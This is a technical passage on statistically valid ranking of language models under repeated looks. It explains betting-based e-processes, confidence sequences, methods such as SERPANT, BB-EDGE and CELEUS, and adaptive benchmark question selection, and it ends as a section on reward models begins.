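Arena's rule that a privately tested model needs "enough fresh votes" doesn't specify when to stop counting. Readers check a leaderboard whenever they like, and a developer may stop collecting votes once a result looks clear. Group-sequential boundaries allow several looks, but only if the evaluator plans the looks and the total sample in advance. An e-process needs neither plan and is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth.

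### Testing by betting

Suppose the hypothesis is that model A is no better than model B, so people prefer A's answer at most half the time. A gambler who doubts this starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets a fifth of their current wealth on A in every vote, at even odds. Each win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each loss by 0.8. If A wins exactly half the time, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and if A wins less often, it is below 1. The gambler can't expect to make money unless A is better, so a large gain is evidence that A is better. The evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20.

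After 60 wins in 100 votes, the wealth is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. An ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.028 for the same votes, so an evaluator who had planned exactly 100 votes could call A better. The gambler has to continue because the wealth is still below 20. If A keeps winning 60% of its votes, the wealth passes 20 after about 150 votes and reaches about 56 after 120 wins in 200. At 100 votes, the ordinary test requires 59 wins, while the bet requires 63 because it remains valid even if the evaluator checks the result after every vote.

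The mathematician Jean Ville published the inequality behind this in 1939. For a bet that is fair or unfavourable,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20 units. Their expected wealth is still at most 1, because every bet is fair or worse. At any time, the runs that have reached 20 hold at least 20 units and the others hold at least zero, so the expected wealth is at least 20 × P(reached 20). That probability is therefore at most 1/20. The argument works for any number of votes, so it also covers an evaluation that never ends.

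If the two models are exactly tied, the chance of ever reaching 20 is between 4.2% and 5%, so the 5% limit is only slightly conservative here. The lower figure is 1/24, because the win that first brings the wealth to 20 or more can take it no higher than 24. The rejection stands even if the wealth later falls back to 5, because the inequality covers the highest value the wealth ever reaches.

An e-process is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. ERCIM News traces the approach from Ville through Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins, who developed it alongside the more familiar p-values. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) connects its revival to practices such as A/B testing, in which companies compare two versions of a product on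 live users.

The size of the bet doesn't affect validity, but it strongly affects the chance of detecting a real difference. Betting a fifth of the money makes it grow in the long run only if A wins more than about 55% of the votes. If A's true win rate is 52%, the gambler eventually loses almost everything even though A is better. The best fraction to bet at a win rate of w is 2w − 1, which is 0.2 at 60% and 0.04 at 52%. Since w is unknown, the usual solution is to split the starting money among several gamblers who bet different fractions, and to use their total wealth. With five equal shares, the best gambler has to multiply its own share by at most 100, instead of 20, for the total to reach 20 times the starting money.

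### From a test to a confidence sequence

An interval comes from testing every possible win rate in the same way, instead of only 50%. Before each vote, the gambler predicts the probability q that A will win. The wealth staked against a candidate win rate w is multiplied by q/w if A wins and by (1 − q)/(1 − w) if A loses. If w is the true win rate, the expected multiplier is

w × q/w + (1 − w) × (1 − q)/(1 − w) = 1

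With q = 0.6 and w = 0.5, the two multipliers are the 1.2 and 0.8 from before.

The interval consists of the candidate win rates against which the wealth has never reached 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever excludes the true win rate is at most 5%. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the intervals after every vote all contain the true win rate, which makes them a 95% confidence sequence.

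A simple prediction is q = (wins so far + 1)/(votes so far + 2). After k wins in n votes, the wealth against w is then

1 / ((n + 1) × P(k wins in n votes if the win rate is w))

so w stays in the interval as long as that probability is above 1/(20(n + 1)). The table shows the result for a model that wins 60% of its votes.

| Votes | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 44.1% to 74.6% |
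| 1,000 | 57.0% to 63.0% | 54.5% to 65.4% |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% | 58.1% to 61.9% |

The confidence sequence is about 1.6 times as wide after 100 votes and nearly twice as wide after 10,000. Other prediction rules make it narrower at some sample sizes and wider at others.

### Choosing the next pair from earlier votes

Each pair of models on a leaderboard has its own wealth, which the platform updates only when that pair receives a vote. The platform can choose the next pair by any rule based on past votes, because a fair game stays fair when a gambler uses past results to decide which rounds to sit out.

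In the two-comparison example from the start of the report, the average win rate was 0.425 instead of 0.5. The wealth has no such bias. Whether or not the second comparison takes place, its expected value is 1.2 after a first win and 0.8 after a first loss, so its mean is exactly 1.

This also means the platform needn't log its sampling probabilities, keep them above zero or make them converge, all of which inverse probability weighting would require. If the platform never shows a pair, that pair's wealth stays at 1, so the test cannot produce a false claim about it.

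The test is valid only if A's chance of winning, given everything that happened before the vote, including the choice of pair, is the one the hypothesis describes. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 30% of essay prompts, and the target population is half coding and half essays, so the models are tied. If the platform starts sending this pair mostly coding prompts because A did well on them, each vote on a coding prompt multiplies the wealth by an average of 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08. The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 50 coding votes, and the platform wrongly announces that A is better. Drawing the prompt independently of the pair prevents this.

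Repeat voters can also break the condition. Suppose every visitor votes ten times on the same pair of models, A and B, and always prefers the same one, with half of the visitors preferring each. A visitor who prefers A multiplies the wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and a visitor who prefers B multiplies it by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The average is about 3.15, although the models are tied. Counting each visitor as a single observation would restore the guarantee.

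The wealth measures evidence against the hypothesis that A was no better than B throughout the voting, so drift can make a correct rejection out of date. If A was ahead in spring but the two are level by autumn, the wealth from spring can still justify rejecting the hypothesis, even though voters no longer prefer A.

### SERPANT

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these bets to build a ranking method called SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing). They presented it at ICML in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*.

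SERPANT runs one e-process for each ordered pair of models, so "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" have separate wealths. With M models, there are M(M − 1) ordered pairs. SERPANT limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of ever making a false claim about any pair, with a Bonferroni correction that divides the permitted error equally among the pairs. For ten models and a 5% limit, each of the 90 pairs gets 0.056%, and the wealth needed to claim that one model is better rises from 20 to 90 × 20 = 1,800.

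The gambler's wealth grows exponentially, so the number of votes needed to reach that threshold grows only with the threshold's logarithm. The table shows roughly how many votes a pair needs if the gambler bets the best fraction for the pair's true win rate.

| True win rate | One pair (threshold 20) | 10 models (1,800) | 129 models (330,240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23 | 57 | 97 |
| 60% | 150 | 370 | 630 |
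| 55% | 600 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 52% | 3,700 | 9,400 | 15,900 |

Testing 16,512 ordered pairs instead of one raises the number of votes needed per pair only about fourfold. The gap between the models matters much more, because halving a small lead quadruples that number. The gap also explains where the savings come from, since a platform that gave every pair 2,500 votes would waste most of them on lopsided contests that 100 votes could have settled.

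SERPANT uses a tournament to choose which models to compare next, based on the outcomes so far. This concentrates votes on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. If it has certified that A is better than B and B is better than C, it can also conclude that A is better than C without any votes on that pair. Comparing the nine pairs of neighbours in a ranking of ten models could therefore in principle establish their order, without comparing all 45 pairs. Neighbours tend to be the most closely matched, though, and if each model won 55% of its votes against the next, those nine comparisons would take about 13,500 votes in total.

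Chaining assumes that preferences are transitive, so a rock-paper-scissors cycle could lead to a false claim. Claims tested directly don't depend on this assumption or on the Bradley-Terry model. A platform that suspects cycles can turn chaining off, but it will then need more votes.

The certified claims also give rank sets, as they do in PP-Rank. In a field of ten, a model certified as better than seven others must be in the top three. SERPANT's extension to top-k selection aims to identify the k best models without ordering them, so it can stop before separating first place from second.

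### Rank Confidence Sequences

Benchmarks produce a different kind of data, in which every model answers the same questions and gets a score on each. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, September 2026) adapts the bets to this setting. The evaluator shuffles the questions before starting and runs every model in that order. For each ordered pair of models, each question multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ if only the first model is right, 1 − λ if only the second is right, and 1 if they do equally well. Here λ is the fraction of wealth bet, and the method averages the wealth of five gamblers with λ between 0.03 and 0.5.

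Because the benchmark is finite, the method can improve on these odds. Suppose A leads B by 50 correct answers after 600 of 1,000 questions. If A were no better overall, B would have to gain at least 50 on A over the remaining 400 questions, an average of at least 0.125 per question. The fair odds shift to reflect this, so the gambler now profits even from a question that both models get right. At λ = 0.25, such a question raises the gambler's wealth by 3.6%.

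SERPANT corrects for each ordered pair separately, whereas Khosravi and Huo test whole orderings of the models, with ties allowed. An ordering such as "B first, A second, C third" contradicts the claims that A is better than B, that C is better than B and that C is better than A. If the ordering is true, the wealths for those three claims should stay small, so the method discards the ordering once their average reaches 20. It certifies a claim once it has discarded every ordering that contradicts that claim.

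Suppose the wealth is 80 for "A is better than B", 50 for "A is better than C", and zero for the other four claims. A Bonferroni correction for six ordered pairs requires a wealth of 120, so it certifies nothing. The orderings approach certifies that A is better than B because it can rule out every ordering in which that claim is false. It rules out an ordering when the claims that are false under it have an average wealth of at least 20. Under a three-way tie, all six claims are false, and their average wealth is 130/6, or about 21.7. The lowest average is 80/4 = 20, for the ordering that ties A and B above C.

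Three models have only 13 orderings, but eight have 545,835 and twenty have about 2.7 × 10²¹. For larger sets of models, Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a faster shortcut that may certify fewer differences. In simulations with six models, testing orderings certified only about 7% more true differences than SERPANT's correction after 500 questions, and at most 3% more after 4,000. The shortcut did almost exactly as well as Bonferroni. The choice of bets mattered more. When six models' accuracies were two percentage points apart, a single gambler with λ = 0.25 certified only 7 of 15 pairs after 20,000 questions, compared with 14 for the five gamblers together.

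#### False claims under monitoring

To measure the effect of repeated checks, the researchers simulated six models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. They compared their method with two standard rank sets designed for a single check, one based on a paired z-test and the other on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which two models differ. The table shows how often each method made at least one false claim, which should happen in at most 5% of runs.

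| Simulated models | McNemar | Paired z-test | Rank Confidence Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No exact ties, some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With all six models tied and only a single planned look, the standard methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the failure. The problem is worst when models are tied and shrinks quickly when they differ. On real benchmark results for twenty leading models, the standard methods made false claims in at most 4% of random question orders, apart from one case where McNemar's test did not suit the type of score. Repeated looks are therefore riskier when comparing versions of the same model than when ranking a varied field.

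#### Stopping one model at a time

The method lets an evaluator drop a model as soon as the question about it is settled. The model's wealths then freeze at their current values, which can't create a false claim because the decision to drop it used only past scores. In a simulation with twenty models, identifying the top three this way required 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when every model kept running until the last one was settled.

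Khosravi and Huo also used recorded answers from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public benchmark ranking. Determining whether each model was in the top three on MMLU took only 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far below the top. With only the twenty highest-scoring models, it took 31% of their full evaluation. The full set used about as much computation as 24 complete runs of a single model, and the top twenty used about as much as six.

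They also tried Pocock's group-sequential design, with ten planned looks, on the twenty simulated models. It needed about as much evaluation as their own method but settled every model's status in only 56% of runs, compared with 99%. Part of their method's advantage comes from the finite-benchmark odds, which the z-test in the Pocock design didn't use.

The guarantee requires a fixed list of models and an order of questions that doesn't depend on the scores. Using earlier answers to choose informative questions breaks the guarantee for the same reason the coding prompts did, so adaptive benchmarks need a further correction.

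### BB-EDGE

A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, because its software picks words partly at random. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, treat this randomness as the source of uncertainty. Their method, BB-EDGE, also dates from September 2026. Its target is a model's average score over endless repetitions of the same benchmark. When they ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of the single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs. Three closely matched models accounted for all the reversals.

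Treating such a benchmark as a stream of votes can lead an evaluator to declare a winner between tied models. Suppose a benchmark has 50 coding questions followed by 50 essay questions. A does better on 70% of the coding questions and B on 70% of the essays, so they tie overall. If the evaluator uses multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 and checks after each coding question, the wealth is more likely than not to reach 20 before the essays begin. A random question order would prevent this, and BB-EDGE prevents it by updating only after a complete run of the benchmark.

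Within a run, BB-EDGE divides the questions into blocks and assumes that results are independent between blocks but not within them. For example, all the turns of one conversation belong in the same block, because an early mistake can spoil the later answers. The bet on each block must be proportional to its number of questions. Suppose one block has 80 questions, on which A trails by 0.025 per question, and another has 20, on which A leads by 0.1. The overall difference is 0.8 × (−0.025) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0. Betting one unit on each block would have an expected gain of −0.025 + 0.1 = 0.075, so the wealth could grow even though the models are tied. Gao and colleagues prove that only proportional bets rule out such a gain for every pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

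The wealth also includes a penalty for results that earlier runs failed to predict, so BB-EDGE certifies steady differences faster than erratic ones. Its correction for multiple claims starts near SERPANT's threshold and falls as evidence builds up:

threshold = 20 + Σ (20 − wealth)

The sum covers every ordered pair whose wealth is below 20. With ten models and one strong claim, the threshold can be as high as 1,800. If the wealth of 45 claims has passed 20 and the wealth of the other 45 is close to zero, the threshold falls to 920.

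#### The comparison with SERPANT

Gao and colleagues simulated ten models in five tied pairs, on a benchmark of 100 questions repeated up to 100 times. They adapted SERPANT to process the results question by question, and also tested t-Holm, which uses ordinary t-tests and is meant for results that are checked only once. The table shows how often each method made a false claim at some point.

| Benchmark results | t-Holm | Adapted SERPANT | BB-EDGE |
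|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same gap on every question | 24.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Dependent within blocks | 23.6% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Gap varies by question | 30.2% | 57.4% | 0% |
| Both | 21.2% | 89.6% | 0% |

These figures are a reason not to use SERPANT on fixed benchmarks, which it was not designed for. They don't show that it fails on human votes with fresh prompts. In the one setting that matched its assumptions, SERPANT kept its error rate low and certified the top four models after about 19 repetitions on average, compared with 24 for BB-EDGE. But results on a vote platform can also be dependent, as in the example of visitors casting ten votes.

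On the real GSM8K results, BB-EDGE certified 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs (26,380 queries). The fastest other method with a valid guarantee needed six runs (79,140 queries). On ACEBench, a test of how well models use software tools, BB-EDGE certified the top four after four runs, while that method needed 17. BB-EDGE left first place undecided because the two leading models' scores were too close.

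With many repetitions, even trivial differences can be certified, so BB-EDGE lets the evaluator set a minimum margin in advance. On GSM8K, it certified IBM's Granite-4.1-8B above Microsoft's Phi-4 with a lead of 0.71 percentage points, but no longer did so when the required margin was one point.

The guarantee requires independent runs. If a provider stores answers and reuses them in later runs, 20 runs would be little more informative than one, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the score table alone. The evaluator also needs a reason, based on the benchmark, to treat the blocks as independent. If it isn't clear which questions are independent, treating each run as one block is safe, but in the simulations this took two to three times as many runs to certify the top four.

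### Fewer claims at an early look

An evaluator who will look at the results only once, early in the evaluation, detects more true differences with an ordinary fixed-sample test. The table compares Khosravi and Huo's method with a fixed-sample method based on paired z-tests, showing the percentage of true differences among the 395 leaderboard models that each method certified.

| Benchmark | Anytime, at a quarter | Fixed-sample, at a quarter | Anytime, halfway | Fixed-sample, halfway |
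|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 62 | 63 | 77 | 74 |
| GSM8K | 63 | 66 | 78 | 75 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 6 | 26 | 17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18 | 22 | 48 | 39 |
| TruthfulQA | 19 | 35 | 55 | 53 |

After a quarter of the questions, the anytime method is slightly behind the fixed-sample method on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and far behind on TruthfulQA, which has 817. By halfway it is ahead on all six benchmarks, partly because it uses the number of questions remaining, which the fixed-sample method ignores. It would lose that advantage on an endless stream of questions. In simulations of such a stream, with several near-ties among six models, it certified 11.6 of 15 differences after 2,000 questions, compared with 12.0 for the fixed-sample methods.

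Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that anytime-valid testing had a similarly modest disadvantage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, a fixed-sample test left four unresolved and an anytime-valid test left five.

Some real differences can go undetected however long the test runs. With Khosravi and Huo's five default bets on an endless stream, every gambler's wealth tends to zero if two models disagree on 30% of questions and their accuracies differ by less than about 0.45 percentage points. Adding smaller bets lowers that limit but slows the detection of larger gaps.

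### New models and hidden variants

Leaderboards keep adding models, but Pocock's boundaries and Rank Confidence Sequences cannot accommodate new models once the evaluation has begun. Gao and colleagues handle this by dividing the 5% error limit in advance. The original leaderboard might get 2.5%, the first new model 1.25%, the next 0.625% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth addition would get 0.0024%, which raises the threshold for a single claim from 20 to about 41,000. The evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so it increases only about 3.5 times.

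When a new model joins, the existing models don't have to run again, because the evaluator can replay their stored results alongside the new model's. The new model must have joined for reasons unrelated to those results, such as its public release. Adding questions, however, changes the target, so every wealth resets to 1 and the evaluator needs fresh runs.

None of these guarantees covers claims that the evaluator doesn't count. Khosravi and Huo point out that their method accounts for the choice of when to stop, but not for the choice of which private variants to disclose. Suppose a developer tests ten variants against an equally good rival, using separate votes and a threshold of 20 for each. The chance that at least one variant appears better can be as high as 40%. Raising the threshold to 200 brings that limit down to 5% and takes about 77% more votes per variant, but the evaluator has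 to know that ten variants were tested to choose that threshold.

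## Benchmarks that choose their own questions

Khosravi and Huo's method lets an evaluator stop a benchmark early, but only if the order of the questions doesn't depend on the scores. Adaptive benchmarks don't meet this condition because they choose each question based on earlier answers.

Choosing benchmark questions adaptively is meant to reduce the cost of evaluation. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites a price of $9,337 for one run of HELM, a large collection of tests. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) mentions a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks that cost about $40,000. Much of that money pays for predictable results, since a strong model gets nearly every easy question right.

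Evaluators account for adaptively chosen questions in two ways. Some rely on a statistical model of the questions and report the ability it implies. Others estimate the plain average score across the benchmark, correcting for how they chose the questions.

### Computerised adaptive testing

The first approach comes from educational exams. It uses item response theory, which gives each question (or "item") a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each test-taker an ability θ:

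P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the question as the opponent and an added factor a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Each answer adds a²P(1 − P) to the information about θ, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to the recorded answers of 102 language models. Their software always gives a new model the unused question with the most information at the model's current ability estimate. Suppose that estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5, and three questions remain.

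| Question | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 1% | 0.03 |

The software selects question 2, although the model will probably get it wrong. A wrong answer would lower the estimate only to 0.45, while a correct one would raise it to 0.89.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints saved during the training of six models. On MMLU, it gave steadier scores than random sampling with fifty times fewer questions, and it better predicted how the checkpoints would rank on a related benchmark. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a similar method that cuts the number of questions by up to 90%, but notes that a new benchmark or a safety test may have no past results for estimating how hard its questions are.

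Ability is also a different target from accuracy. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different abilities. For example, if two questions have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2 and 1, a model that answers only the first correctly gets an ability of 0.42, and one that answers only the second correctly gets −0.42.

The intervals rely on the formula, which may not fit a new kind of model. Suppose arithmetic questions have a discrimination of 2 and knowledge questions 1, and older models were about equally able at both. A new model has an ability of 2 in arithmetic but 0 in knowledge. The software mostly selects arithmetic questions, because a well-matched one gives four times as much information as a well-matched knowledge question. After 100 well-matched arithmetic questions, the standard error is 0.1, and the formula predicts that the model will correctly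 answer 88% of knowledge questions of difficulty 0. It actually answers 50% correctly, and more arithmetic questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The difficulties are uncertain too, because with 102 models, the two numbers for each question are estimated from 102 right-or-wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work on how such small samples of models affect the estimates.

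### Weights for questions that nobody asks twice

The second approach grew out of active learning, in which developers choose the most useful training examples to label. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that remove the bias this selection causes, and *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies them to test data.

Suppose a model has answered four questions and got one wrong, so its error rate is 25%. An expert has time to check two answers. The evaluator suspects the wrong one and makes it twice as likely to be picked as each of the others. The expert therefore checks it 70% of the time, and the plain average gives an expected error rate of 35%. Ordinary inverse probability weighting gives an expected 20%, because it treats the second pick as a draw from all four answers when only three remain.

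Farquhar and colleagues instead treat the results already seen as known, and use each new result, divided by its sampling probability, to estimate the total for the rest. Every pick then gives an unbiased estimate of the whole pool. A plain average of those estimates would count early picks too heavily, so they combine them in a way that gives the pick at position m the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

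Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of answers checked, and q is the probability of picking an answer from those that remained. In the example, the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.75 if the expert checks it first and 0.67 if the expert checks it second. The expected error rate is 0.4 × 0.75/2 + 0.3 × 0.67/2, which is 25%. If the evaluator picks uniformly or checks everything, all the weights are one.

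Hofmann and colleagues' software always asks the top-ranked question, so every other question has zero probability of being sampled, and no weighting of the results can give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding an exploration rate, which gives every question some chance of being asked.

For these weights, Kossen and colleagues show that the best rule picks each answer with probability proportional to its expected loss, which for accuracy is the chance that it is wrong. Once the evaluator also has a prediction for every question, the best rule instead puts little effort into checking almost certain failures, because the predictions already account for them.

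### A fixed number of questions

Wu and colleagues use predictions in this way in a method called FAQ (Factorized Active Querying). From old results, they give each question and each model a short list of numbers whose combination predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They update the new model's numbers after every answer. Each round then gives an estimate of accuracy:

average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N × q)

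Say a model's predicted chance of answering correctly averages 62% across the benchmark. If the model fails a question that had a predicted chance of 70% and was sampled with twice the uniform probability, that round's estimate is 0.62 − 0.70/2, or 27%. The average over many rounds estimates the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. Because this is the augmented weighting from bandit experiments, bad predictions don't bias the estimate.

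Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on recorded answers from 4,400 models, using the older half as historical data and the newer half for testing. FAQ matched the precision of uniform sampling with roughly a quarter to a fifth of the questions. Coverage of its 95% intervals was within one percentage point of the target even at the smallest budgets, and it did not fall for more recent models. When only 0.1% of the historical results were available, FAQ lost most of its advantage.

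These intervals are valid when the number of questions is fixed in advance. FAQ draws questions with replacement, so it can select the same one twice. Wu and colleagues warn that simply forbidding repeats can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

### Active queries with a confidence sequence

An evaluator who watches the interval and stops when it is narrow enough needs a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds two from FAQ's predictions, both by betting against each candidate accuracy.

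The first construction bets on FAQ's per-round estimate. If the candidate accuracy is c, each round multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × (estimate − c). The stake λ must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative, even when a rarely sampled question produces an extreme estimate. For a candidate accuracy of 50%, the stake can be up to 0.67 under uniform sampling, but only 0.05 if some questions have just 5% of the uniform probability. Choosing questions more aggressively can therefore slow the test down.

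The second construction compares two sets of predictions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, with predicted chances of a correct answer of 90% and 70%, and the candidate accuracy is 60%. Under uniform sampling, the closest pair of chances to these predictions that averages 60% is about 72% and 48%. A correct answer to the first question multiplies the wealth by 0.90/0.72 = 1.25, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.10/0.28 = 0.36. No other valid bet makes the wealth grow faster on average if the predictions are right, but wrong predictions reduce its performance more than that of the first construction.

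Hsu and Shekhar simulated new models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Some simulated models resembled the historical ones, some were much weaker or stronger, and for one, different questions were hard. No rule for choosing questions was best in all five settings, but uniform sampling with the first construction was competitive in each. Models unlike the historical ones generally took longer to evaluate. Each setting had only 16 runs, so small differences between the rules mean little.

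The code tests only a grid of 400 candidate accuracies, and the researchers acknowledge that this does not in general preserve the guarantee. The method also draws questions with replacement, so 500 uniform draws from 500 questions would leave about 184 unasked. An evaluator who instead asked each question once would know the benchmark accuracy exactly.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

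An interval can be narrow by luck. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% and the evaluator stops once the interval is narrow enough. The evaluator uses the ordinary formula and starts checking after ten questions. In 35% of runs the model gets all ten right, so the calculated standard error is zero and the evaluator stops with an interval from 100% to 100%.

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) reports a less obvious failure in Cer-Eval, an earlier method that sorts questions into groups to narrow its interval. Cer-Eval's guarantee assumes fixed groups, but its software learns the groups from the same results it uses to compute the interval. In a simulation that stopped once the 95% interval was five percentage points wide, the interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

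CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time. Like the weights of Farquhar and colleagues, its calculation treats results already observed as known. It fills in the rest with predictions from a small language model and corrects them with each new result, divided by its sampling probability. It then uses a betting method to turn these estimates into a confidence sequence. Every remaining question has a sampling probability of at least 40% of the uniform level. The table shows the median number of labels needed for an interval five points wide.

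| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | MMLU | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, uniform sampling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| New calculation, uniform sampling | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard method and labelled only 2.8% to 4.6% of each pool. But the new calculation alone accounted for 62% to 82% of that reduction, before predictions or adaptive choice were added.

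A developer who only wants an interval of that width can use about 1,540 random questions, fixed in advance, which give an ordinary 95% interval at most five points wide at any accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation, requires about 2,950. Both numbers are smaller than the number CELEUS used. Watching the interval is more useful for deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold such as 80%, because the number of labels needed then depends on how far the model's accuracy is from the threshold.

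CELEUS estimates accuracy on the wider population that the questions came from, so part of its interval's width remains no matter how many labels the evaluator collects. With the paper's settings, a pool of fewer than about 3,500 questions can't give a five-point interval even if the evaluator labels all of it. The method also needs the model's answers to the whole pool before it starts, so it saves expert labels but no model calls. On a benchmark with a published answer key, it would save almost nothing.

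### Finding the best model on a budget

PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, saves model calls. It runs an upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithm, with one arm per model, to find the model with the highest benchmark accuracy. Each round tests the chosen model on 64 unseen questions drawn uniformly at random, so only the choice of model is adaptive.

PULSE scores each model by combining its observed results with predictions for its unseen questions, and corrects the predictions much as CELEUS does. A weight between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of poor predictions. In tests with 1,000 models, PULSE reached a 95% chance of finding the best model with up to 46% fewer calls than the same bandit without predictions. A version that used the predictions without correcting them did worst in every test, behind even the bandit without predictions.

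Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on PULSE's chance of success for a fixed budget. For 1,000 models, a three-point lead and their budget of 540,800 calls, this bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence for PULSE at this scale is therefore its record over 500 repetitions. The winner's score also has selection bias because the winner was picked as the best.

### Ranking models on continuous scores

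*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing from right-or-wrong answers to scores between 0 and 1, which are used to grade summaries and translations. One such score is the share of words that a summary has in common with a reference text. The expected score μ follows the item-response formula with a discrimination of 1, and the variance is k × μ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise. A question then gives about μ(1 − μ)/k of information. On one summarisation measure k was about 0.06, so a single score gave about as much information as 17 right-or-wrong answers.

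The software tests several models at once and concentrates on neighbours in the ranking whose order is still uncertain. Within each of these pairs, it tends to test the cheaper model. It stops when it reaches 95% confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair or has spent its budget.

In the main experiment, the researchers ranked four models at a time, using question difficulties estimated from 17 others. With 2% of the questions, the method put about 88% of pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. With the same number of questions, random selection matched the full benchmark's order for 81% of pairs, and a fixed set of the most informative questions matched it for 86%. Most of the saving therefore came from asking fewer questions, and choosing them adaptively added a moderate gain in accuracy.

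The method was correct on 99% of the pairs it ordered confidently, but it called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. It also required 68 complete runs upfront (17 models at four settings each), so it yields a net saving only after about 70 new models.

A separate test used three models from developers whose models had not been used to estimate difficulty. The method still ordered 88% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the fixed set, which ranked the models in nearly reverse order on one benchmark. This suggests that difficulty estimates often carry over to other developers' models, but three models are too few to show that they would do so for a new kind of system.

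The 95% confidence applies to one pair of models, checked once. Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five equally good models, the chance of falsely ranking at least one above another is about 18%, even without repeated checks.

### Comparing the savings

| Method | Target | Relies on the item model being right? | Valid if stopped at any time? | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | Benchmark accuracy | No | No | Up to 80% of questions, against uniform sampling |
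| Active confidence sequences | Benchmark accuracy | No | Yes, without the grid shortcut | No consistent gain over uniform sampling |
| CELEUS | Accuracy on a wider population | No | Yes | 54% to 62% of labels, against a standard e-process |
| PULSE | Which model is best | No | No | Up to 46% of calls, against a bandit without predictions |
| Adaptive ranking | Order of models on the full benchmark | Yes | No | 98% of questions, against the full benchmark |

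The percentages have different baselines, so the method with the largest one isn't necessarily the most efficient. For a developer with a few thousand past results per question and a fixed budget, the evidence is strongest for FAQ. Without those past results, it is hard to do better than a random sample of fixed size.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends raising the exploration rate or running the full benchmark if repeated runs give different scores. A developer can check a method with little compute by replaying it on the stored answers of a recent model whose full score is known.

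## Reward model validation: actively chosen labels and Arena's AutoEval

A reward model learns from human votes to give each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the gap between two answers' scores to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models and to pick the best of several answers. Since July 2026, Arena has also used them to rank new models.

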